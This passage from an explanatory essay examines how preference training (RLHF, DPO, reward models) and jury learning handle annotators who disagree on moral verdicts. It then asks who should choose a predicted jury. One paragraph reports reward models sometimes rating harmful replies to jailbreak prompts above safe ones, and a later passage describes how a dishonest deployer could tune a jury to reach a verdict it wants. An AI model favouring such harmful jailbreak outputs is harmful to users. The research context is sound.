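where π₀ stands for the probabilities before this stage. The KL term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which discourages strange text that happens to score well, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the higher-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is true even if only 51% of annotators prefer it. With the penalty, the best probabilities are proportional to

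π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

After training, the odds of "acceptable" therefore equal the starting odds multiplied by (52/48)^(1/β), where 52/48 is the annotators' odds. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10.

| Penalty weight β | Chance of "acceptable", starting from 50% | Chance of "acceptable", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 55% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

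With a weak penalty, a lead of four votes is enough to make the chatbot almost never call the act wrong. The drawback of a strong penalty, shown in the last column, is that the chatbot keeps much of the tendency it had from earlier training, which did not come from the 100 annotators' votes. A chatbot that began by saying "wrong" 80% of the time would still say so 64% of the time with β at 0.1, although most annotators preferred the other answer.

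GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. On their account, successfully optimising this objective causes the loss of variety, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in small artificial models. With a penalty weight of 0.02, 99.6% of the models' outputs were valid, but the distance between their distribution and the intended one was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model of the same kind could have reached 0.36.

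Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model's probabilities directly from the comparisons. DPO still implies a reward for each answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Fitting a 52 to 48 preference with that reward gives the same probabilities as in the table. As with soft labels, keeping only the most likely answer hides the disagreement, even if that answer's probability is only 52%.

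### The Borda count inside the reward model

With only two possible answers, the reward model ranks them as a majority vote would. With more than two, it follows a different rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects people's choices is missing from the reward model's input. They call this hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one example. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count:

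BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a over b)

The sum runs over all n answers b, and an answer counts as tying with itself, at 0.5. The Borda count is therefore the average share of annotators who prefer an answer to the others. It ranks answers in the same order as the points system under which Z won the earlier 23-voter election.

Suppose the chatbot can also call the act "questionable". The 52 annotators who accept the act rank "acceptable" first, "questionable" second and "wrong" third. Of the other 48 annotators, 28 rank the answers in the opposite order, and 20 put "questionable" first, "wrong" second and "acceptable" last.

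| Answer | Preferred to "acceptable" | Preferred to "questionable" | Preferred to "wrong" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | – | 52% | 52% | 0.51 |
| "Questionable" | 48% | – | 72% | 0.57 |
| "Wrong" | 48% | 28% | – | 0.42 |

"Acceptable" beats each of the other answers head to head, but "questionable" gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda-like rules. Whether it is a failure here is debatable, since "questionable" is a compromise that nobody ranks last.

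The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, which may not happen in real projects. The choice of pairs can change which answer the reward model ranks first, even if everyone's opinions stay the same. If nobody had compared "questionable" with "wrong", the model would have ranked "acceptable" first, because its training data would not have included the preference of 72 people for "questionable" over "wrong".

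Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If between 17 and 27 of the 52 claimed to prefer "wrong" to "questionable", "acceptable" would win, but if 29 or more did, "wrong" would win, the result they like least.

Like a simple majority, the Borda count ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot, most of whose users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 richer users and gives 20 units to each of 20 poorer users, the net benefit is 320 units. But 80% of users vote against mentioning it, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's comparisons between answers can always recover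 the average benefit.

### Training for a spread of answers

Xiao and colleagues tried to stop the second stage from exaggerating majorities. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). The probabilities that maximise this average are proportional to e^r(y), so the chatbot in the example would say "acceptable" 52% of the time and "wrong" 48%.

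In its pure form, this method made the output of one small model, OPT-1.3B, read unnaturally. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A revised method applied the variety term only to answers that were already reasonably probable under the starting model. This reduced the divergence between each model's preferences and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger Llama-2-7B, but neither came close to an exact match.

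GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good but improbable answers until all good answers are equally likely. They report that this increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. For a moral question, somebody would have to decide which answers count as good. If both answers in the example did, the chatbot would give each half the time, even if the vote had been 80 to 20.

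Both methods preserve disagreement across many conversations, but each user sees only one answer. This has the same drawback as following a randomly chosen annotator, and users wouldn't know that the other answer was almost as likely.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a distribution of rewards in place of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a spread σ for every answer, and predicts that annotators prefer a to b with probability

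Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread signals that something hidden divides the annotators. The model can't learn this from the 52 to 48 vote alone, because a small gap with a small spread fits it as well as a large gap with a large spread. It needs comparisons with other answers too.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models' input did not include the instruction. The share of variation that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the instructions.

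The researchers then scored pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts. Two models that gave each answer a distribution of scores did worse when the researchers compared the averages, favoring the harmful answer for 30.5% and 32.1% of prompts. Those rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% when the researchers used the bottom 1% of each distribution instead. The improvement came from this cautious scoring rule, which marks down any answer that some annotators might strongly dislike. A developer who used the rule for moral questions would give great weight to the annotators who object most.

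### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer can also train one reward model for each group. In the shared example, group A prefers "acceptable" by 70 to 30, a reward gap of 0.85, and group B prefers "wrong" by 90 to 10, a gap of 2.20. The developer still needs a rule for combining the two models. *MPO* (2025) compares the two common rules, maximising a weighted average of the rewards and maximising the lowest reward, and notes practical limitations in both.

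Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, chose the second approach, which applies the principle of protecting the worst-off group. Their training objective is

maximise over π: min over groups u of (average reward for u) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, the software finds the group whose average reward is lowest and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

The table applies both approaches to the shared example, with even starting odds and β at 0.1.

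| What training maximises | Chance that the chatbot says "wrong" |
|---|---|
| One reward model for all 100 annotators | 31% |
| Average of group rewards, weighted 70 to 30 | 66% |
| Average of group rewards, weighted equally | 99.9% |
| Lowest group reward, with zero at each group's less preferred answer | 28% |
| Lowest group reward, with zero midway between the answers | 50% |
| Lowest group reward, with zero at each group's preferred answer | 72% |

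The second row reverses the majority's verdict even though it weights the groups by size. Group B is nearly unanimous, so its reward gap is large, and averaging treats that agreement as strength of feeling. The last three rows differ only in where they set the zero on each group's reward scale. Comparisons determine the difference between two rewards but not their absolute level, so the developer has to choose a zero before asking which group is worst off, and in this example the answer depends on that choice.

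Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps. This sorts people by how they judge, so someone in group A who usually agrees with group B could be placed with group B.

They first tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, using artificial preferences. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive film reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while the max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This worked because one review could satisfy both preferences, whereas no single verdict can satisfy people who disagree about whether an act is wrong.

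In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%. On one dataset, a chatbot trained at 10:1 beat the untrained model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, while the max-min chatbot scored 57.5% and 60%. But the max-min method seems to have learned from an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained at 1:1, which scored 56% and 52%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so some of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

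One could extend this approach by giving each person their own reward model, as Freedman did with her simulated jurors. This would probably work worst for the people it should protect, since Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagree with the others.

A developer could also use a predicted jury as the reward model. If six jurors came from each group, an average of 60% would prefer "wrong", giving a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the chatbot would then say "wrong" 98% of the time. The jury would change which answer the chatbot nearly always gives, but the 40% of jurors who disagreed would have almost no effect on what users read. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes votes from a model and checks them with formal proofs, so it is not an example of this approach, despite its name.

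### Three aims for a pluralistic model

These remedies pursue different goals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three ways in which a language model could serve people with conflicting values.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. If a user asked about the act in the example, the model would explain why some people condemn it and others accept it. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, and someone has to decide where that range ends. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for training models to do this because a model trained to give one answer may favour some perspectives and exclude others. Of the three aims, only this one lets an individual user see the disagreement without asking. A user who wants a decision may find the model less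 helpful.

A steerable model adopts a particular view on request, for example by answering as most of group B would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting to a culture or an individual user as a form of steerability. Steering avoids a collective vote, but a model that adapts to each user may just confirm what that person already thinks. The survey also describes PERSONA, a dataset for studying pluralism that simulates 1,500 users. Such data can test whether a model follows descriptions of invented people, but the results would need checking against real people.

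A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would, as in the method of Xiao and colleagues. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues this aim using survey data on how people's values divide on each question. It contrasts this approach with an earlier method that uses a separate language model to simulate each community and weights the outputs by the community's share of the population. The earlier method works only if each simulation represents its community well, which is hard to test. Real survey data avoid this assumption for the questions surveyed, but users will also ask a chatbot questions that no survey has covered.

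*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* cites evidence that standard training may reduce this third kind of pluralism. A model can also achieve one kind and not another. For example, a chatbot that always explained both sides of the act would satisfy the first kind, but it would never give the plain verdicts that the third requires.

### Keeping every rating in training

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether keeping annotator disagreement changes a language model, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. About three people rated each response,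 and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO, handling conflicting ratings in five ways. They then compared the toxicity of each model's answers with that of the untrained model's answers.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average, rounded | −0.229 |
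| Use the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer.

The result for averages complicates that conclusion, because averages achieved about 95% of the reduction and performed comparably to keeping every rating, without recording any individual's dissent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the strength of the ratings, which a majority vote discards. Consistent with this, reducing the five-point scale to two options shrank the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. The methods also differed in how much data they used. Only about 15% of responses had unanimous ratings, so the method trained only on those responses probably had just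 a few hundred examples. But the amount of data can't explain why averages beat majority votes, because both give one rating per response.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the trained models still reflected minority views. A model can become less toxic without reflecting any of them. During testing, each model always gave its most likely answer, so its answers would not have shown any variety in its probabilities.

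A second experiment trained models on feedback from particular groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored slightly lower on toxicity (by 0.035) than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore affected the models, but much less than the method of handling disagreement did. Members of the same group disagreed considerably with one another, so none of these models represented a shared group view.

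Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A higher score for emotional awareness means that the answers came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black participants had rated the original responses 44% higher on this quality than White participants, so they may have applied a different standard. The experiment can't show which group's feedback was better.

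Toxicity and emotional awareness also differ from verdicts on conduct. People can disagree about how toxic a response is and all still welcome a milder one, but when they disagree about whether an act is wrong, a change that pleases one side may displease the other. The study supports keeping detailed ratings when everyone wants roughly the same improvement, but leaves open what happens when people want different changes.

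### Use in deployed models

None of the studies described here reports that a developer has trained a deployed chatbot with group rewards, reward distributions or a predicted jury. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further methods from 2025 and 2026, including one for healthcare and one that learns from the preferences of communities. Their publication isn't evidence that companies use them, though companies may do so without announcing it.

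The closest thing to a report of practical use is an inference by Xiao and colleagues, based on public information, that OpenAI limited this kind of bias by stopping training early. Early stopping keeps a model's probabilities closer to where they started, so it preserves a minority's answer only if the model was already likely to give it.

Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. RLHF could have caused this, but so could the pretraining text.

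## Who chooses the jury and how that choice can be constrained

Someone has to choose the members of a predicted jury, whether it is used to remove posts or to reward a chatbot's answers. In the shared example, moving a couple of seats between groups A and B can reverse the verdict, so the deployer needs to justify how it allocates seats. Several justifications are reasonable, but they lead to different juries.

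### Six grounds for a seat

Suppose the act is a museum's display of human remains that collectors took from a burial site a century ago. Group B is the annotators from the community whose ancestors were buried there, and group A is everyone else. That community supplied 30 of the 100 annotators but makes up only 10% of the country's population. The table gives one plausible jury for each ground, assuming jurors vote in the same proportions as their group.

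| Ground | Seats for A | Seats for B | Expected share voting "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 11 | 1 | 35% |
| Equal seats for each group | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Effect of the decision on the juror | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Expertise | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| Past exclusion | 7 | 5 | 55% |
| Random draw from the annotators | 8.4 on average | 3.6 on average | 48% |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority over the system as representatives of the public. If a jury's role is to provide evidence about what the community thinks, the obvious method is to give each group seats in proportion to its population. Proportional seats also treat all citizens as equals, but they give group B only one of the twelve seats on a question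 about its own dead.

Giving each group equal seats keeps a small group from losing every vote. Coyne mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when their numbers would not normally earn them a representative. But the outcome depends on how many groups the deployer recognises. If the deployer split group A into religious and non-religious people with identical opinions, three groups would get four seats each, and the expected share voting "wrong" would fall from 60% to 50%.

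Jurors can also be chosen by how much the decision affects them. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and that averaged labels may disregard those who face the worst consequences. These people may also know more about the harm. According to standpoint epistemology, a theory of how social position shapes knowledge, outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will hurt someone. Coyne takes this as a reason to prefer a diverse panel to a proportional one when the question is what causes harm. *Reclaiming the Loop* (Munir, 2026) similarly proposes considering annotators' identities when assigning items to them. Courts, however, usually exclude people with a stake in the case because they may not be impartial. A judge would probably dismiss a juror whose ancestors' remains were the subject of the case. Researchers who study the remains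 have a stake too, so the deployer would also have to decide whose interests count and how much.

Choosing jurors by expertise favours group A in the table because most of the annotators trained in archaeology or museum work belong to it. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, which counts everyone's view, to "expert-driven" labelling, which counts only some people's. They would ask doctors about medicine and all members of a community about its norms. They also regard lived experience as a kind of expertise, which would move seats back to group B. An archaeologist may know what the remains can teach us, and a member of group B may know what the burial meant, but neither kind of knowledge settles whether the display is wrong. Coyne argues against treating annotators as sources of evidence when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard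 settles the question. A deployer that seats moral experts assumes that such a standard exists and that it can tell which people know that standard.

One reason to give group B extra seats is that nobody consulted it when the collectors opened the graves or when the museum displayed the remains. This past exclusion offers little guidance on how many seats would make up for the wrong or how long group B should keep them.

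A random draw gives every annotator the same chance and prevents the deployer from picking favourites, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on chance. If annotators split 48 to 52 between "wrong" and "acceptable", a single jury of twelve would reach "wrong" in about 32% of draws and "acceptable" in 44%, and would tie in the rest. Drawing many juries reduces the effect of chance, but their combined votes would roughly reproduce the 48 to 52 split, and so bring back the majority rule the deployer was trying to avoid.

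Three of the six grounds lead to "wrong" and three to "acceptable". A deployer could combine them but would have to decide how much weight each deserves.

### Choices that come before the seats

We can separate groups A and B in this case only because someone recorded which annotators belonged to the community. If the dataset had recorded gender instead, and men and women were equally likely to call the display wrong, the expected share of jurors calling it wrong would be 48% however the seats were divided between them. The deployer could then publish a jury balanced by gender without accounting for community membership, the difference that affected the result.

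The deployer also chooses the pool of annotators. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online comments about controversies involving celebrities, recruited people interested in the subject instead of crowdworkers. The 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers, and the pool was unbalanced on some demographic characteristics. A deployer could form a jury with equal numbers of men and women from this pool, but every juror would still be a student, an activist or a researcher.

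The deployer also decides which topics get a different jury, and when to use a jury at all. Gordon and colleagues leave open which comments a platform should send to a jury, and how it should weigh the verdict against the output of other software or a human moderator's opinion. A deployer could therefore set up a fair jury but consult it only on cases where it would accept either verdict.

### What moderators did with twelve seats

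Gordon and colleagues studied how people might use this freedom. They surveyed 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all from the chat platform Discord. Each moderator read sample comments and then filled the twelve seats on a jury for a hypothetical social media platform, specifying the jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and excluded the other two because the moderators had used the category "other" to mean "anyone".

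The researchers compared the moderators' juries with the average make-up of the annotators who had labelled each comment in the original dataset. This pool was 74% White. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve instead of three. They also contained 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors, a ratio that is high partly because the pool had very few. Some moderators asked for more people with a particular combination of characteristics than the dataset contained, so the researchers had to leave out an average of 4% of the requested jurors.

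The juries' predicted verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier in 13.6% of decisions on average. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. In an evenly divided population, two annotators would disagree about 50% of the time.

The 13.6% cannot all be attributed to the moderators' choices, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. The jury-learning network had predicted the average ratings of ten real annotators more accurately than the ordinary classifier did, so the two models would have disagreed on some comments even if the jury had matched the original pool. Running the network with a jury that matched that pool would have separated the two effects. Close cases also tend to change first under any new method, which may explain part of the difference in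 disagreement. The votes were also predicted by the network rather than cast by real juries.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness when explaining their jury choices, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Four wanted more minority jurors, and one reduced the number of seats for groups that might harm minorities. That last decision required the moderator to judge which groups were harmful before the jury had judged any comments, though many people would sympathise with it.

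When asked why some groups should have more say than others, seven moderators cited relevant experience or knowledge, and six cited marginalisation or historical harm. Three considered whether a group was likely to find the same content toxic as other groups did, which means they were choosing jurors partly by the votes they expected, apparently with good intentions. The study gives little idea of how a company would behave, because the moderators were all under 35 and had nothing to gain or lose from an imaginary platform's verdicts.

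### Moral authority in the deployer's hands

Critics of jury learning can argue that it moves moral authority from the majority to the deployer. If 52 annotators form a majority, they win a majority vote because there are more of them, but a deployer who composes the jury decides how much their numbers count.

The deployer can also see how each annotator will probably vote before choosing the jury. Litigants in American courts have much weaker information. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains that in important trials they hire consultants to study questionnaires, demographic details and personal impressions of potential jurors, and to advise lawyers on which ones to remove. These consultants are guessing about strangers, and the other side can hire its own, whereas a deployer has a predicted vote for every annotator and no opponent. Gordon and colleagues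 designed a search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, in order to show how fragile the verdict is. A dishonest deployer could use the same search to get the answer it wanted with the least conspicuous jury.

It could get a convenient verdict without picking jurors by hand. In the museum case, it could try all six juries in the table, keep one that gives such a verdict, and present the matching reason for choosing that jury as its principle.

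Coyne classes jury learning as a system in which annotators exercise authority, because Gordon and colleagues justify it in terms of whose opinions should count. But on Coyne's account, annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative group and the organisation agrees to be bound by their judgments. Jury learning requires neither condition. Coyne also argues that annotators can't exercise independent authority if designers select them for agreeing with the designers. A jury chosen for its verdict therefore merely extends the deployer's judgment. Presenting that judgment as the public's would risk what Coyne, following other philosophers, calls "agency laundering", in which responsibility seems to pass to the annotators while the designers keep most of the control.

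Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training also involves choosing whose opinions count, without making that choice explicit. The recruited annotator pool was 74% White, and majority voting gave the largest group's opinions the most influence without anyone having to defend the result. They write that "we have to make a choice" because no single classifier can satisfy people who disagree.

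This is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority vote is neutral, but it doesn't show that the deployer is the right person to choose the jury. It also leaves out the difference between neglect and intent. A careless recruiter produces a skewed pool without knowing which verdicts will follow, whereas a deployer with predicted votes can know the verdicts before choosing a jury. Majority vote offers only a little protection against choosing a jury for its verdicts, since a recruiter can also tilt the pool.

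The deployer should arguably keep some authority too. Coyne argues that companies have property rights in their models and an interest in how those models address users, and that leaving decisions to developers ensures that someone is accountable for any harm. This seems right for a chatbot's tone. On politically controversial questions, Coyne thinks it would be more responsible for developers to seek binding input from the public. The museum's display is closer to a political controversy than to a question of tone.

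Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer who selects racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, will get a racist model. They think jury learning is unlikely to change existing power structures much. They also warn that platforms could use it to avoid taking a position on difficult policies and to escape blame for moderation decisions. They insist that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for the classifier's output.

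A group given most of the seats on a jury may still have no control over which questions are put to a vote. Fleisig and colleagues cite an argument that including people in a dataset can forestall calls for more radical change. For example, the museum could give group B ten of the twelve seats on a jury about the display and never put the return of the remains to a vote.

### Publishing the jury and letting people test it

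Gordon and colleagues propose that any organisation using a predicted jury should disclose its composition to the people with a stake in its decisions. They did not test this recommendation in the moderator study. Disclosure would let group B discover that it had one seat in twelve and ask why, but it would not reveal that the deployer had tried twenty other compositions first.

A deployer could answer that suspicion by publishing the jury's composition before seeing any predicted votes, and by using the same jury for a long series of cases. Jurors chosen to produce one verdict would then also vote on all the other cases, which would make it harder to tailor individual verdicts. But a deployer that wanted a stricter or more lenient system overall could still choose a jury that leaned that way.

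A jury can also be less diverse than its published composition suggests. Baccini and Re (2024), in *Is the Panel Fair?*, studied three panels that evaluated Italian research in economics, statistics and business. The board of a government agency appointed the first two directly, while the members of the third were drawn at random. Members of the appointed panels were much more closely linked through joint papers, the journals they published in and their institutions. Baccini and Re conclude that balancing visible characteristics such as gender and affiliation does not guarantee a range of outlooks. Three panels are a small sample, and colleagues who write papers together may still disagree about other people's work. But a jury with "six seats for group B" raises the same doubt about its range of outlooks unless the deployer also discloses how it picked the six.

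Gordon and colleagues also propose a public version of their software, in which anyone could try different juries on the same text. Group B could then see how much its single seat affected the verdict, which a list of seats wouldn't show. But this conflicts with annotators' privacy. The researchers' own interface displays jurors' backgrounds and past labels, and they worry that an attacker could recover private views or characteristics from such a system. A public version would probably have to hide some of the details that people need to inspect a verdict. Its users would also be testing the model's predictions, which tend to be least accurate for people with unusual views, and the deployer would choose which model and which annotators the public could test.

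### Challenging exclusions

Both of these measures let outsiders see a problem but don't oblige the deployer to fix it. Gordon and colleagues hope to encourage discussions that they compare to a *Batson* challenge, named after the 1986 US Supreme Court decision that barred prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race. If the defence objects to a removal and shows grounds for suspicion, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether it is genuine.

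A deployer that copied this procedure would need people entitled to object, a list of forbidden reasons and an independent judge. The list would be particularly awkward to write, since the *Batson* rule forbids lawyers to exclude a juror because of race, while jury learning openly allocates seats by race, so a White annotator can't fill a seat reserved for a Black juror. A rule against choosing jurors for their expected votes would fit the purpose better, but it would also apply to the three well-meaning moderators, and a deployer could evade it by citing another reason, such as relevant experience.

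American courts provide some evidence about how selection works when two sides take part. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that minority groups are underrepresented in jury pools before lawyers remove anyone, so a right to challenge removals can't fix the problem. Prosecutors disproportionately remove younger jurors and defence lawyers older ones, although another study suggests that these removals may partly cancel out. When a deployer composes a jury alone, no opposing side can offset its choices.

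Cohen and colleagues propose a procedure in which one side sorts the candidates into as many sets as there are seats, and the other side picks one person from each set. Suppose there are three seats and nine candidates, ranked from 1, the most likely to call the display wrong, to 9, the least likely. The rules require one set of two candidates and two sets of three.

- If the side that wants "wrong" does the sorting, it expects its opponent to pick the most lenient person in every set. Its best choice is {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, and the opponent picks 2, 5 and 8.
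- If the side that wants "acceptable" does the sorting, its best choice is {9, 8}, {7, 6, 5} and {4, 3, 2}, and the opponent again picks 2, 5 and 8.

Either way, the jury has one strict, one middling and one lenient member. Cohen and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the most representative sample possible on three measures of distance from the whole population. For the 100 annotators, it would produce a twelve-person jury split six to six, the closest twelve people can get to 48%.

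The proof assumes the two sides want opposite things and both know how the candidates rank. An annotator model could supply the ranking, to the extent its predictions are accurate. But the procedure reproduces the pool's division of opinion, so it can't give group B the extra seats it might deserve because of past exclusion or the effect of the decision. Someone also has to choose the pool and decide who speaks for each side.

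### Letting stakeholders choose

Another option is to let the people affected by the decisions design the system. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a news-sharing site who experiments with juries, then invites community members to test different compositions and agree on one. They also cite research in which juries of platform members made contested moderation decisions seem more legitimate.

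Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried a version of stakeholder control with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. The charity's staff decided where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places might mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to decide how much convenience to give up for fairness.

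Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible deliveries, and software used these choices to learn a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. They then looked at example decisions from the learned model and from their own rules, and chose the one that represented them better. For each new donation, each participant's chosen model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation.

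Unlike the annotators on a predicted jury, these participants knew that a model would vote on their behalf and could reject one that misrepresented them. They said they trusted the resulting system and considered it fair. In a test on the charity's past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. This evidence is better than the evidence for any of the proposals from Gordon and colleagues, but it comes from one small charity whose stakeholders broadly shared its aims. People who disagree about displaying the dead may be much harder to satisfy.

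The organisers still controlled much of the process. The charity recruited donors, volunteers and recipient organisations from its own contact list, and the researchers accepted volunteers roughly in the order they replied, with some attention to diversity. All but one of the participants were White. The people who ate the food took no part because, Lee and colleagues explain, they generally knew nothing about the delivery process and the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests. The charity's own staff counted as stakeholders. The researchers chose which factors the models could consider, keeping those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. They also chose the Borda count. The charity's staff received the system's recommendations and made the final decisions.

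Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes, from the food-rescue side, working with researchers to choose the factors. These included how long a recipient had gone without a donation and whether it had a refrigerator. Apart from statistics on food insecurity, all the information was already in the organisation's database. Unless someone collects more data, stakeholders can argue only about what the organisation has recorded.

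Choosing the stakeholders raises the same problem as choosing jurors. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) recommends selecting them for each decision by urgency, legitimacy and power, in that order. Group B's claim may be urgent and legitimate, but the museum has more power, and someone has to judge how to weigh these. People can also contribute to a system without controlling it. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), researchers built systems from components that different people had contributed, but acknowledged that they had assembled and operated the systems centrally.

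### Drawing lots

Citizens' assemblies choose ordinary people by lot to discuss a public question. Random selection makes it harder for organisers to choose their allies, but it is rarely used alone. Organisers often set demographic quotas, and Cohen and colleagues cite research on how to meet them while giving each volunteer a fair chance of selection. Colorado, Michigan and California choose the citizens who draw electoral boundaries through a lottery, several rounds of vetting by non-partisan bodies, and limits on how many members can come from each party. The people who set the quotas and vet the candidates can still influence the result.

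The Italian panels provide some evidence that a lottery can break up networks of colleagues. Baccini and Re also cite an experiment with mock juries in which racially mixed groups deliberated longer and more accurately than all-White ones. The minority jurors' contributions only partly explained this, because White jurors also made fewer factual mistakes on mixed juries. The benefit came from jurors talking to each other, so a predicted jury with the same mixture wouldn't get it, since its members never meet.

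A lottery may therefore be more useful for choosing who designs the jury than for choosing the predicted jurors. Citizens drawn by lot could hear from the museum and group B, decide which grounds should count, and set the categories and the number of seats. The software would then apply the jury composition they chose to individual cases. Coyne describes a similar division of labour in Collective Constitutional AI, where a representative outside group writes the principles and a language model applies them.

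The deployer would still commission the assembly, frame its question and decide whether to follow its answer. Coyne compares an organisation that gives authority to its annotators with a government that sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it. The comparison holds only if the deployer gives up the power to dissolve the assembly or call a new one when it dislikes the result.
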